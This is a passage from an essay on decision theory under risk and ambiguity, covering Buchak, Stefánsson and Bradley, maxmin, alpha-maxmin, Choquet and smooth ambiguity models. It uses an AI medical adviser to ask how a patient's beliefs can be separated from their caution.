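They therefore test the idea with a full theory of regret. Under one such theory, people should choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. In the first choice, A can leave a person with one million when they could have had five, and B can leave them with nothing when they could have had one. The same is true of C and D in the second choice, so anyone who chooses A by this rule must also choose C. But most people choose A and D. A theory of disappointment, which compares each prize with the average prize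 of the same gamble, does lead to A and D, but only by violating the axiom that the redescription was supposed to save.

Pettigrew's method is more complete, since it adjusts every outcome of every option, and it gives the usual choices. But it is still trivial in Baccelli and Mongin's sense, because no two options ever share an outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz nonetheless prefers, like Pettigrew, to keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function. Schwarz grants that defining utility over material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. Advice from an AI looks like one of those purposes, since the utility of ten more years of life can stay fixed while the forecasts change.

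### Desires about chances

A person might also care about chances directly. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) argue that risk attitudes are desires by Buchak's own standard, which is that we try to make the world fit our desires. Someone who values every dollar equally but prefers $5 to a gamble worth $5 on average will turn down bets and hedge the risks they already have. That looks very much like trying to make the world fit a desire. Such a person wants good results to be spread evenly over the ways things might turn out.

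Stefánsson and Bradley extend a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people believe and desire propositions to various degrees. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about objective chances, such as "this patient has a 60 per cent chance of recovery". Such a chance is a feature of the world, perhaps a long-run frequency, so people can have beliefs and desires about it as they can about the weather.

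In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the desirability of a 60% chance of recovery must lie exactly 60% of the way from that of failure to that of recovery. This fits the idea that once you know whether you have recovered, you shouldn't care what the chance was. Stefánsson and Bradley think this idea is a claim about what is worth wanting, and that a person can reject it without being inconsistent. The cautious patient might give a chance x of success a desirability of 100 × x². A 40% chance is then worth 16, a 60% chance 36 and an 80% chance 64. Buchak's formula gave the same values, but here they describe what the patient wants.

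Because these curves come from desires, they can differ from one good to another. A professional gambler may care only about average winnings in the casino and be extremely cautious about health. This removes Armendt's worry about using one risk function for everything, but it also means an AI cannot learn the patient's attitude to surgery from their bets.

The framework also covers people who like some risk. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (Bradley 2015) describes a mountain climber who enjoys a climb only if it carries some danger, but not too much. Buchak's risk function r never falls as the probability p rises, so it cannot represent this taste unless one redescribes the climb.

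If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, the two-way split still works, with the AI reporting the chances and the patient deciding how much those chances are worth. But the patient must now supply much more than utilities for success, failure and medication. The AI might report any chance of success, such as 0.07, 0.6 or 0.83, and the patient's desires must cover them all. If the operation has three possible results, the patient needs a value for every combination of their chances. Buchak's theory derives all these values from one curve and the utilities of the results, while Stefánsson and Bradley's framework doesn't specify how the values vary with the chances. No patient could list so many values, so an AI would have to ask about a few and assume a pattern for the rest.

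Choices between gambles and sure amounts would not be enough on their own to establish the pattern. Stefánsson and Bradley cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which the median person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. These figures show how much money each chance was worth to that person, but not how much of the pattern comes from the value of chances and how much from the value of money.

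Jeffrey's theory has a related difficulty. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that the theorem behind it does not generally separate beliefs from desires on the basis of preferences alone. Suppose a patient is indifferent between surgery and medication. They may think that surgery has a 50% chance of success, and that failure is as far below medication as success is above it. Or they may think that the chance is 75%, and that failure is three times as far below medication as success is above it. In Jeffrey's theory, both descriptions can fit all the patient's preferences. But if the AI puts the chance at 60%, surgery is better on the first description and medication is better on the second.

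To remedy this, the philosopher James Joyce adds the person's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. Mongin and Baccelli think this departs from the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences. That may matter to a theorist, but an AI adviser can ask the patient how likely they think success is.

### When the chance itself is uncertain

Bradley uses desires about chances to explain Ellsberg's choices without giving up expected utility. He simplifies the urn to three balls, one red and the other two black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Each bet then gives a chance of winning $100 that depends on what is in the urn:

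| Bet on | Two black | One black, one yellow | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a person thinks the three mixtures are equally likely, and let U(x) be the utility they assign to a chance x of winning. They will prefer red to black if U(1/3) is greater than the average of U(2/3), U(1/3) and U(0). They will prefer black or yellow to red or yellow if U(2/3) is greater than the average of U(1/3), U(2/3) and U(1). The first condition simplifies to 2 × U(1/3) > U(0) + U(2/3), and the second to 2 × U(2/3) > U(1/3) + U(1). So the usual choices maximise expected utility for anyone who gains less utility from each additional 1/3 chance of winning than from the one before. Such a person dislikes uncertainty about their chances for the same reason that someone with a flattening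 utility curve for money dislikes uncertainty about their income.

Mongin and Baccelli dispute this result because it depends on which chance becomes part of the outcome. Bradley uses the chance of winning the bet. Mongin and Baccelli would instead use the chance of drawing a ball of the colour that was actually drawn, which makes Ellsberg's choices violate Savage's axioms again. For a patient, at least, Bradley's version seems more natural, since a patient cares about the chance of recovery.

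A more serious problem is that the cautious patient's curve bends the other way, which makes a patient who avoids known risks seek unclear ones. At 100 × x², each extra point of chance is worth more than the last. The patient turns down an operation with a known 60% chance of success, because it is worth 36. Suppose instead that the operation either always works for people with the patient's condition or works for only 20% of them, and the AI thinks the two equally likely. The overall probability of success is still 0.6, but surgery is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 4 = 52, so the patient prefers it to medication.

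Stefánsson and Bradley recognise that curves of this kind imply a liking for ambiguity, which they say has little empirical support. They explain caution and dislike of ambiguity together by having the curves for both money and chances flatten. But this cannot explain caution in a patient who values every year of life equally. A curve for chances that flattens all the way from 0 to 100 never falls below a straight line, so a 60% chance of success would be worth at least 60, and the patient would choose surgery. In this framework, someone whose caution has nothing to do with the diminishing value of the good itself must therefore like ambiguity in at least some cases.

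It also matters whether the AI's 0.6 is an objective chance or a degree of confidence. The patient's biology may already determine whether the operation will work, and the AI may be 60% confident that it will. The objective chance is then either 0 or 1, and surgery is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 to the patient, who values an objective 60% chance of success at only 36. The AI would therefore have to report its beliefs about the chances, because the patient could not work out which value to use from a single probability of success.

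### Could the weights be pessimistic beliefs?

Pessimism about the operation can't by itself explain the patient's caution. Success has a probability of 0.6, so with r(p) = p², a prize for success gets a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, just as it would if the patient thought success had a probability of 0.36. But if the prize is for failure, failure gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for success. No single probability of success can be both 0.36 and 0.84, so the patient would have to believe that the operation's result depended on the bet.

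A real pessimist would also choose differently. Someone who thought the operation had a 0.36 probability of success would rather win the prize if it failed, which they would consider 64% likely. The patient would rather win the prize if it succeeded, because they give that bet a weight of 0.36 and the other a weight of 0.16. Buchak infers beliefs from preferences of this kind, so the patient counts as agreeing with the AI that the operation will probably work.

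Some risk functions make the mismatch harder to see. With r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, the weights of opposite bets always add up to 1. But with three equally likely results, a bet on any one gets a weight of about 0.26 and a bet on any two gets about 0.74, which is more than twice as much. The weights behave like probabilities in every case only if r(p) = p, in which case the person maximises expected utility.

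The weights may still contain beliefs mixed with something else, especially when people have to judge the odds for themselves. Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, shows how to divide them into a risk part and a belief part. Suppose the patient, before hearing from the AI, is indifferent between a prize if the operation succeeds and the same prize with a known probability of 0.5, perhaps from an urn. Then 0.5 is the belief part, F. The risk part, w, is the weight the patient gives to known probabilities. If w(p) = p², success has a decision weight of 0.5² = 0.25. In general, for an event A with decision weight W(A),

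W(A) = w(F(A))

Wakker's method uses only choices, so nobody has to say how likely they think an event is. But it needs comparison bets with known probabilities, and it assumes the value of a bet with a single prize is the weight of the event times the value of the prize. To treat F as something like belief, Wakker also requires people to be less sensitive to differences in likelihood when the odds are unknown than when they are known. In an extreme case, a person treats every uncertain event as fifty-fifty. The requirement is met exactly when F is subadditive, meaning roughly that F for "A or B" is no larger than F(A) + F(B) when A and B cannot both happen. Most of the experiments Wakker reviews fit this condition, including one by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Frank Vossmann and Martin Weber that measured F directly.

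Even so, F need not be a probability. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, a person might be indifferent between a bet on red from the unknown urn and a known 0.4 chance of the same prize, and likewise for black. The values of F for red and black then add up to only 0.8, although one of the two colours must be drawn. Wakker concludes that F must also contain a preference for one source of uncertainty over another if belief in an event and belief in its opposite should add up to 1. Separating that preference from belief takes a third stage. Preferences in the three-colour urn problem violate the sensitivity condition, because F is below 1/3 for black and for yellow but 2/3 for the two together.

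Wakker's division shows which part of the weight an AI could properly correct. If the patient accepts the AI's 0.6 as known odds, that number replaces the F of 0.5, w stays the same, and the weight of success rises from 0.25 to 0.36. An AI that mistook 0.25 for the patient's belief and replaced the whole weight with 0.6 would remove the patient's caution along with the mistaken guess. If F also contains a dislike of unclear odds, even replacing F alone would remove that dislike, which was not a mistake about the operation.

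If the decision weights were beliefs, it would be up to the AI to correct the patient's caution. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, that caution is one of the patient's desires, and an AI that ignored it would ignore part of what the patient wants. On Pettigrew's view, the patient also has to supply the utilities, along with r so that the AI can recalculate them when its forecast changes. On Buchak's view, the patient again supplies r, but r is not a desire, so it is less obvious that someone choosing for the patient must defer to it.

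## Does a set of probabilities show what someone believes or how cautious they are?

So far the patient has mostly treated 0.6 as the definite chance of success. Often the odds are less clear, as when the patient has read several reports that put the chance anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Many theories of ambiguity then use a set of probability functions, called a set of priors, instead of a single one. Someone may choose as if their set were wide because they know little, or because they dislike acting on the little they know. An AI could replace the set with a better one if it reflected only the person's beliefs, but it may also reflect their caution.

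*Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) describes an experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley priced bets with a $100 prize. On average they would pay about $41 to bet on the temperature in San Francisco and $25 to bet on Istanbul's. They priced both sides of each bet, so the gap can't come from thinking one side more likely. They presumably knew less about Istanbul, but the prices don't show how much less they knew or how much they minded knowing less.

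### The maxmin rule

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler consider someone with too little information to settle on one probability function. Under the maxmin rule, this person considers several and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set runs from 0.4 to 0.8, surgery has an expected utility of between 40 and 80. The rule values it at 40, so the patient chooses the medication at 50.

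Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the rule weaken independence, applying it only when the part that two options share is a sure thing. They add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options finds a coin toss between them at least as good as either. Suppose someone's set of probabilities for drawing red from Ellsberg's unknown urn runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Under the rule, a bet on either red or black for a prize worth 100 is worth 25. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the coin toss is worth 50. Uncertainty aversion allows people to value this kind of hedge. The theory assumes that they weigh the coin's known odds according to expected utility.

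Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms, and isn't indifferent between all options, chooses as if by the maxmin rule with exactly one set of priors. (The set must include its endpoints and every average of its members.) But the set is unique only if we assume that the person always judges an option by its lowest expected utility across the set, so the result doesn't separate beliefs from values the way Savage's does.

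Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the set in two ways. It can replace the single prior as a description of the person's beliefs, or it can list the possible probability distributions in a statistical problem. In the second case, the rule is the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950.

### Ann and Bob

Hill gives an example in which it matters what the set means. Ann and Bob are each considering a billion-dollar bet that a ball drawn from an urn will be black, and they have been told only that every ball is black or white. Both follow the maxmin rule. Ann chooses as if her set of probabilities for black ran from 0 to 1, and Bob as if his ran from 0.25 to 0.75. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, the bet is worth 0 to Ann and 25 to Bob.

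Bob may have further beliefs that rule out the extreme mixtures, or he may have the same beliefs as Ann but be more willing to act on poor evidence. Economists usually treat that willingness as a taste, like a taste for risk. The maxmin model can't distinguish these explanations, because it allows two people to differ only in their utilities and their sets of probabilities.

Now suppose an AI examines the urn and reports that between 40% and 60% of the balls are black. If Ann and Bob both adopt this range, the maxmin rule values the bet at 40 for each of them. That is reasonable if they differed only in their beliefs. But if they differed in caution, Bob should still be keener on the bet than Ann, and the rule can no longer reflect this because they now have the same set of probabilities.

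Hill points out that an expert may report a set of probabilities in good faith and still let a taste for caution affect it. A narrower range is more informative but more likely to be wrong, and how to balance the two is partly a value judgement. If an AI reports 0.4 to 0.8 when it could have reported 0.5 to 0.7 with less confidence, it has made some of that judgement for the patient.

### A separate number for caution

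The alpha-maxmin rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, seems to provide what the maxmin rule lacks. It uses a weight α between 0 and 1:

value = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility

An α of 1 gives the maxmin rule, and an α of 0 counts only the best case. If the set of probabilities runs from 0.4 to 0.8, surgery is worth 40α + 80(1 − α), or 80 − 40α. This equals the medication's 50 when α is 0.75, so a patient with a lower α chooses surgery.

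Economists often treat the set as the ambiguity a person perceives and α as their attitude to it. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, think this simple interpretation has helped make the rule popular in applied work. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), for example, adopts the rule for a central planner partly because the rule takes the set directly as an input. An AI's range could be that input, and the patient would then keep their own α and utilities, much as they keep their risk function in Buchak's theory.

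However, choices don't generally reveal α. Bob's value of 25 fits a set of 0.25 to 0.75 with an α of 1, but it also fits Ann's set of 0 to 1 with an α of 0.75. The same can happen to patients. Clara and David both value success at 100, failure at 0 and medication at 50, but have different sets and different values of α:

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Set for success | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
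| α | 0.75 | 1 |
| Value of 100 if surgery succeeds | 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 | 50 |
| Value of 100 if surgery fails | 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 | 30 |
| Value of surgery with the AI's set, 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 68 = 53 | 48 |

Before they hear from the AI, Clara and David agree on the value of every bet on or against success. Both value a bet at its worse outcome plus a fixed share of the difference between its two outcomes. The share is 0.5 if success pays better and 0.3 if failure does. Both are also indifferent between surgery and medication, so an observer could not tell from any record of such choices which of them had made it.

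Then the AI reports a range of 0.48 to 0.68. If this range replaces Clara's set and her α stays the same, surgery is worth 53 and she should have it. If it replaces David's, surgery is worth 48 and he should take the medication. Clara and David made the same past choices but get opposite advice, so the split is undefined for someone who chooses as they do, unless the AI has other evidence about α.

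A little algebra shows what the choices do reveal. Let m be the middle of a person's range for success and h half its width. If α is at least one half, their weights are

weight of success when it pays better = m − (2α − 1) × h
weight of failure when it pays better = (1 − m) − (2α − 1) × h

An observer who sees weights of 0.5 and 0.3 can work out that the set's midpoint, m, is 0.6 and that (2α − 1) × h is 0.1, where h is half the set's width and α is the weight on the worst case. The observer can't work out α or h separately. The true α could be anything from 0.625, if the set runs from 0.2 to 1, up to 1, which is David's α. This range matters because, with the AI's set, surgery is worth 68 − 20α, so the right advice changes when α is 0.9.

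Frick and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any finite number of states. Except in special cases, a person's choices show whether α is above or below one half, but many values on that side fit those choices, each with its own set of probabilities. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gives axioms for every α except one half and finds that the model inherently allows several representations of the same choices.

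If the AI had reported exactly 0.58, surgery would be worth 58 to both patients and α would make no difference. The difficulty therefore arises when a forecast gives a range, which is also when an attitude to ambiguity matters.

The same problem can arise with ordinary medical news, as in an example from Frick and colleagues. Suppose each patient has one of three conditions. Clara thinks the probability of the first is between 1/6 and 5/6, David thinks it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and both divide the rest equally between the other two. With the same values of α as before, they again make identical choices, and a prize of 100 if a patient has the first condition is worth about 33 to each. A test then rules out the third condition. If they update every probability function in their sets by Bayes' rule, Clara's range becomes 2/7 to 10/11 and David's becomes 1/2 to 4/5. The prize is now worth about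 44 to Clara and 50 to David, a difference nobody could have predicted from their earlier choices.

### Weights that need not add up to one

Choquet expected utility attaches weights directly to events and needs no set of priors. The collection of weights is called a capacity. The definition in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) requires only that an impossible event has weight 0, a certain event has weight 1, and an event has at least as much weight as any narrower event it includes. The weights of success and failure need not add up to 1. An option's value is then calculated as in Buchak's formula, with these weights in place of the transformed probabilities.

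In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler (1989) derived the model by applying the independence axiom only to options whose payoffs never rank two states in opposite orders. A bet on success and a bet on failure rank the states in opposite orders, so each can hedge the other. The restricted axiom doesn't apply to such a pair, so a person can like or dislike hedging without violating it.

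A patient who gives success a weight of 0.5 and failure a weight of 0.3 will make the same choices about surgery as Clara and David. These weights add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 may combine belief and caution. It might even have nothing to do with ambiguity, because a patient who is certain that the chance of success is exactly 0.6 will have the same weights if their risk function has r(0.6) = 0.5 and r(0.4) = 0.3. A bet with a known 60% chance of winning 100 would distinguish this patient, who would value it at 50, from Clara and David, who would value it at 60.

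The Choquet and maxmin models often overlap. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that if the weights are convex, the Choquet value is the lowest expected utility over a set called the core, which contains every probability function that gives each event at least its weight. For two events that can't both happen, convexity means that the weight of "one or the other" is at least the sum of their separate weights. Here, a probability function in the core must give success at least 0.5 and failure at least 0.3, so the core is David's set, in which the probability of success ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. With more than two possible results, the models can differ, because different sets of priors can have the same lowest probability for every event.

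Choice experiments face the same problem of interpretation. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, while the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Under the maxmin, alpha-maxmin and Choquet models alike, people equalise their payoffs across the two states with unknown probabilities over a range of prices.

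The best-fitting α was typically just above one half, which Dembo and colleagues interpret as mild aversion to ambiguity. But if someone considers every probability from 0 to 2/3 for an unclear state, an α of 0.55 gives the same choices as the maxmin rule with a range of only 0.30 to about 0.37. It is therefore hard to tell from choices whether someone has a mild dislike of a lot of ambiguity or an extreme dislike of a little. This problem may not arise for many people, since a model with one fixed probability for each state was the better fit for 44.8% of subjects, and the ambiguity model was the better fit for 42.9%.

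Ozbek's version of the Choquet model lets the weights change with how well off a person is overall, because experiments have found that people often become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. Ozbek grants that a change in the weights may reflect a change in how much ambiguity the person perceives, in their attitude to it, or in both.

### Defining the difference

Some economists have tried to separate belief from caution by defining ambiguity aversion precisely. *Ambiguity Made Precise* (Ghirardato and Marinacci, 1997) defines one person as more ambiguity averse than another if the first chooses a sure outcome over an uncertain option whenever the second does. The two people must have the same utilities, so that differences in how they value the prizes don't affect the comparison. The definition also assumes that sure outcomes are the only options everyone would consider free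 of ambiguity, and that maximising expected utility is the only behaviour that is clearly neutral towards ambiguity.

Under this definition, if two people follow the maxmin rule and one's set of probabilities contains the other's, the person with the larger set is more ambiguity averse. Ann therefore counts as more ambiguity averse than Bob, even if the only difference between them is that Bob believes extreme mixtures are impossible. The definition is useful for ranking how people behave, but an AI can't use it to work out which part of the behaviour to correct.

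*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses a result of Ghirardato and Marinacci to infer a set from preferences. The set contains every probability function for which an expected utility maximiser would be no more cautious than the person. Clara and David both get 0.5 to 0.7, so an AI that followed this method with the maxmin rule would recommend medication to both. The earlier patient with r(p) = p², who fully accepts a probability of 0.6, gets a set of 0.36 to 0.84. Replacing that set with the single number 0.6 would remove all the patient's caution, even though none of it came from doubt about the odds. Ghirardato and Marinacci recognise that their definition includes caution about known odds and suggest "chance aversion" as another name for what it measures. They say that filtering out such caution requires a further set of events that everyone agrees are unambiguous.

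Ghirardato and colleagues instead look for preferences that ambiguity doesn't affect. A person unambiguously prefers one option to another if the preference stays the same when both are mixed with any third option, in any proportion, so the person has nothing to gain from hedging. The researchers prove that these preferences correspond to a unique set of priors, which they call perceived ambiguity. One option is unambiguously preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. The rest of the person's behaviour determines an index of ambiguity aversion between 0 and 1, which can vary from option to option.

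This makes the split well defined, but only by choosing one description of the patient. Anyone whose choices fit the maxmin rule is assigned the maxmin set and an index of 1, so Clara is assigned David's set and his extreme caution. If she has the range 0.4 to 0.8 in mind, she will get the wrong advice. *The [alpha]-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2011) shows that with finitely many states, an α that is the same for every option can satisfy this method's axioms only if it is 0 or 1, so the axioms rule out an α of 0.75 before anyone examines the patient's choices.

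Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of their method. It counts someone who notices ambiguity but ignores it as perceiving none, and it attributes every departure from the independence axiom, including the Allais choices, to ambiguity.

### Asking for more than choices

Another approach is to assume the maxmin rule and measure the set of probabilities. In *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, Schmidt (2019) has people divide lottery tickets between an event and its opposite at various odds. Someone with a single probability will almost always put every ticket on one side, while someone who dislikes ambiguity will sometimes hedge by splitting them. If the person follows the maxmin rule, the odds at which they hedge reveal their range of probabilities exactly.

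In a small experiment, people's ranges for the German stock exchange and for another participant's behaviour were almost as wide as for the ambiguous colour in an Ellsberg urn. The range for the urn narrowed after they saw more draws, as one would expect of a belief. But the narrowing doesn't show how much of the original range was due to caution. Clara and David would hedge at the same odds, and both appear to have the range 0.5 to 0.7. Schmidt accepts that the alpha-maxmin and Choquet models don't allow a similar separation of belief from caution.

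Frick and colleagues identify α by using both the choices a person makes when forced and the rankings the person finds uncontroversial. They assume that the same set of priors underlies both. An option is uncontroversially better if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. Suppose Clara and David compare surgery with a sure result worth 45. If they have to choose, both will choose surgery, because each values it at 50. David will find this ranking uncontroversial, because surgery is worth at least 50 anywhere in his range. Clara won't, because surgery is worth only 40 at the bottom of hers. Uncontroversial rankings identify the set of priors, which makes it possible to infer α from forced choices.

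The method must also assume that if an option does at least as well as another against sure outcomes in both its worst and best cases, the person chooses it. The earlier paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* used the same two kinds of preference but linked them by the maxmin rule, so it had no α to find. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) allows the worst and best cases to come from different sets, and α is still unique as long as the person leaves some options unranked.

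All these results depend on people being able to report which rankings they find uncontroversial. Frick and colleagues mention the economist Igor Kopylov's suggestion to charge people a small fee for the right to change a choice later, instead of relying on their word. Someone who considers a ranking settled shouldn't pay. A patient may also refuse because they dislike fees, but the AI would still have evidence that ordinary choices between treatments don't provide.

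Hill's *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) calls the separation of α from the set "a central sticking point" and uses options with an explicit range of odds to separate them. For example, an AI could offer a prize worth 100 for drawing a winning ball from an urn known to contain between 40 and 80 winning balls out of 100. Clara would value this at 50 and David at 40, which would reveal their different values of α. Once α is known, their choices about surgery would reveal their sets.

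This works only if a person has the same α for ranges that someone else states and for their own uncertainty about an operation. There is some reason to doubt this, because Ghirardato and colleagues cite experiments by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky on how competent people feel about a subject, in which some people sought ambiguity. A patient who avoids betting on an urn with unclear odds may be more willing to accept unclear odds from a trusted surgeon. If so, an AI that estimated α from the patient's choices about the urn would be too cautious about the operation.

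## Which theories of ambiguity keep belief and caution apart?

Two theories of ambiguity represent beliefs and caution separately. In the smooth ambiguity model, a person assigns a probability to each candidate description of the odds, and a curve represents how much they dislike not knowing which candidate is right. In Brian Hill's theory, a person ranks sets of probabilities by how much confidence they have in them, and a separate rule determines how much confidence each decision requires. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) looked for a theory that would let scientists supply the facts and policy makers the values. Besides expected utility, they found only these two that separate beliefs from tastes. If they are right, an AI could replace a patient's beliefs about surgery without changing the patient's caution, even when the odds are unclear.

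### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, consider someone who thinks that any of several probability functions might be the correct one. This person works out an option's expected utility under each candidate, puts the results through a curve φ, and averages them:

value = μ₁ × φ(EU₁) + μ₂ × φ(EU₂) + … + μₙ × φ(EUₙ)

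Here EU₁ is the option's expected utility if the first candidate is correct, and μ₁ is how likely the person thinks that is. If φ is a straight line, the person maximises expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, they dislike options whose expected utility depends heavily on which candidate is correct. Klibanoff and colleagues treat the candidates and μ as beliefs, and φ as the person's attitude to ambiguity.

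Suppose an AI has read conflicting studies and concludes that surgery works for either 40% or 80% of patients like this one, with the two rates equally likely. The expected utility of surgery is then either 40 or 80. Let the patient's curve be φ(x) = −exp(−γx), where a larger γ means more caution. Surgery beats the medication's 50 if

½ × exp(−40γ) + ½ × exp(−80γ) < exp(−50γ)

If we multiply both sides by 2 × exp(50γ) and write y for exp(10γ), this becomes y + 1/y³ < 2, which holds for y between 1 and about 1.839. So the patient should have surgery only if γ is below about 0.061. The table gives the sure utility that each patient would find as good as surgery.

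| γ | Surgery is as good as a sure |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 56 |
| 0.061 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 47 |
| Extremely large | 40 |

The last row is the maxmin value, so the maxmin rule is the limiting case of extreme caution.

The AI can now revise only the beliefs. Suppose further studies make the 80% rate three times as likely as the 40% rate. Surgery then becomes as good as a sure 53 for the patient whose γ is 0.1, and that patient should switch from medication to surgery. The value of γ at which patients are indifferent rises from 0.061 to about 0.137, but no patient's γ changes. Clara and David couldn't get such a definite answer, because their choices fitted more than one α.

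The AI has to keep track of units, though. A γ of 0.061 on a utility scale from 0 to 100 represents the same attitude as a γ of 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI that combined the patient's utilities with a γ from a study that used a different scale, without converting it, would badly misjudge the patient's caution.

### Epstein's paradox and the reply

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, disputes that μ contains only belief and φ only attitude. The argument begins with two urns. A label urn holds three balls, one labelled r and the others labelled b or g in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball from it, and the label determines the contents of a colour urn:

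| Label drawn | Colour urn |
|---|---|
| r | One red, one blue, one green |
| b | One red, two blue |
| g | One red, two green |

People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball from the second urn. Anyone who prefers red to blue because the odds of red are clear should presumably prefer r to b for the same reason. If anything, the odds of b are less clear than the odds of blue, because the set-up guarantees blue a chance of at least one in nine but sets no minimum for b. But the 2005 model assumes that people maximise expected utility when they bet on which probabilities are correct. A bet on the label is a bet of this kind, so the model rules out Ellsberg's pattern of choices for the labels, where ambiguity seems greatest.

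Although few people ever bet on which probabilities are correct, Epstein argues that the simplifying assumption about such bets matters, because ordinary choices do not determine μ and φ uniquely. Klibanoff and colleagues obtained uniqueness by adding these bets, so their reading of μ as belief and φ as attitude depends on how people treat them.

In another version of the experiment, the label urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are labelled r. The person then learns that there are at least 20 of each of the other labels, b and g. This makes the odds of blue less unclear, so a cautious person should pay more for a bet on blue. But b and g still look equally likely, and each label keeps a probability of one third. On Epstein's analysis μ stays the same, so the bet can gain value only if φ changes. Yet φ was supposed to describe the person, who has only learned something about an urn. If φ changes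 with information in this way, an estimate from one setting can't be used in another. An AI that estimated a patient's γ from bets on urns could not justify applying it to surgery. Epstein accepts that the model can compare two people who face the same situation and differ only in φ.

Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that Epstein's description of the problem cannot represent the information that matters. The person learns about the contents of the label urn, so the candidates should be its possible contents. If two of the six balls are labelled r, between zero and four are labelled b, and the chance of drawing blue from the colour urn is between 1/9 and 5/9. Once the person learns that there is at least one b and at least one g, the range shrinks to between 2/9 and 4/9. The average is one third before and after, as long as b and g seem equally likely,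 but a flattening φ penalises the narrower spread less. The bet gains value through the change in μ, with φ unchanged. The same description also yields Ellsberg's choices for both urns, and a stronger preference for clear odds in the label urn, as Epstein thought it should.

Epstein had anticipated this move and objected that it makes the expected utility assumption impossible to refute, at least when the label urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that, before seeing any choices, the modeller must include whatever relevant information the person has. This rule seems fair and rescues the separation, but it requires a lot of whoever reports the beliefs.

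In the medical case, suppose surgery works for 40% of people who carry a certain genetic marker and 80% of people who don't. Nobody has tested this patient for the marker, and the patient's γ is 0.1.

| What the AI knows about patients like this one | Candidate success rates | Surgery is as good as a sure |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly half carry the marker | 0.6 | 60 |
| Either a quarter or three quarters carry it, equally likely | 0.7 or 0.5 | 56 |
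| Either none or all carry it, equally likely | 0.8 or 0.4 | 47 |

In every row the patient has a 50% chance of carrying the marker and a 60% chance of a successful operation. An AI could truthfully report "an even chance that your odds are 40% and an even chance that they are 80%" in all three cases, yet the patient should have surgery in the first two and medication in the third. Leaving beliefs to the AI and values to the patient works only if the AI also reports which of its probabilities are well established and which are its own best guess.

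The second experiment in Epstein's paper is about hedging, and the two sides disagree about it. Suppose two unrelated operations each have a success rate of either 40% or 80%, equally likely. The patient with a γ of 0.1 values each at 47 and would refuse both in favour of medication. Tossing a coin to choose between them makes an expected utility as low as 40 less likely, and the patient values the toss at 51. Under the model, the patient should therefore toss a coin between two operations that they would refuse individually. Under the maxmin rule, the toss is worth 40, the same as either operation. Epstein doubts that aversion to ambiguity gives anyone a reason to randomise between unrelated gambles, while Klibanoff and colleagues find it sensible to reduce the variation in expected utility. Epstein knew of no experiment that tested this.

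### Recovering the parts from choices

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid the disputed assumption about bets on the correct probabilities. They show that ordinary preferences uniquely determine μ, φ and the candidates if the candidates are identifiable, meaning that some observable fact would reveal which one is correct. For an urn, this fact is its contents, which someone can check afterwards, and for repeated events it is the long-run frequency. For a new virus, it might be the reproduction number and the length of the infectious period.

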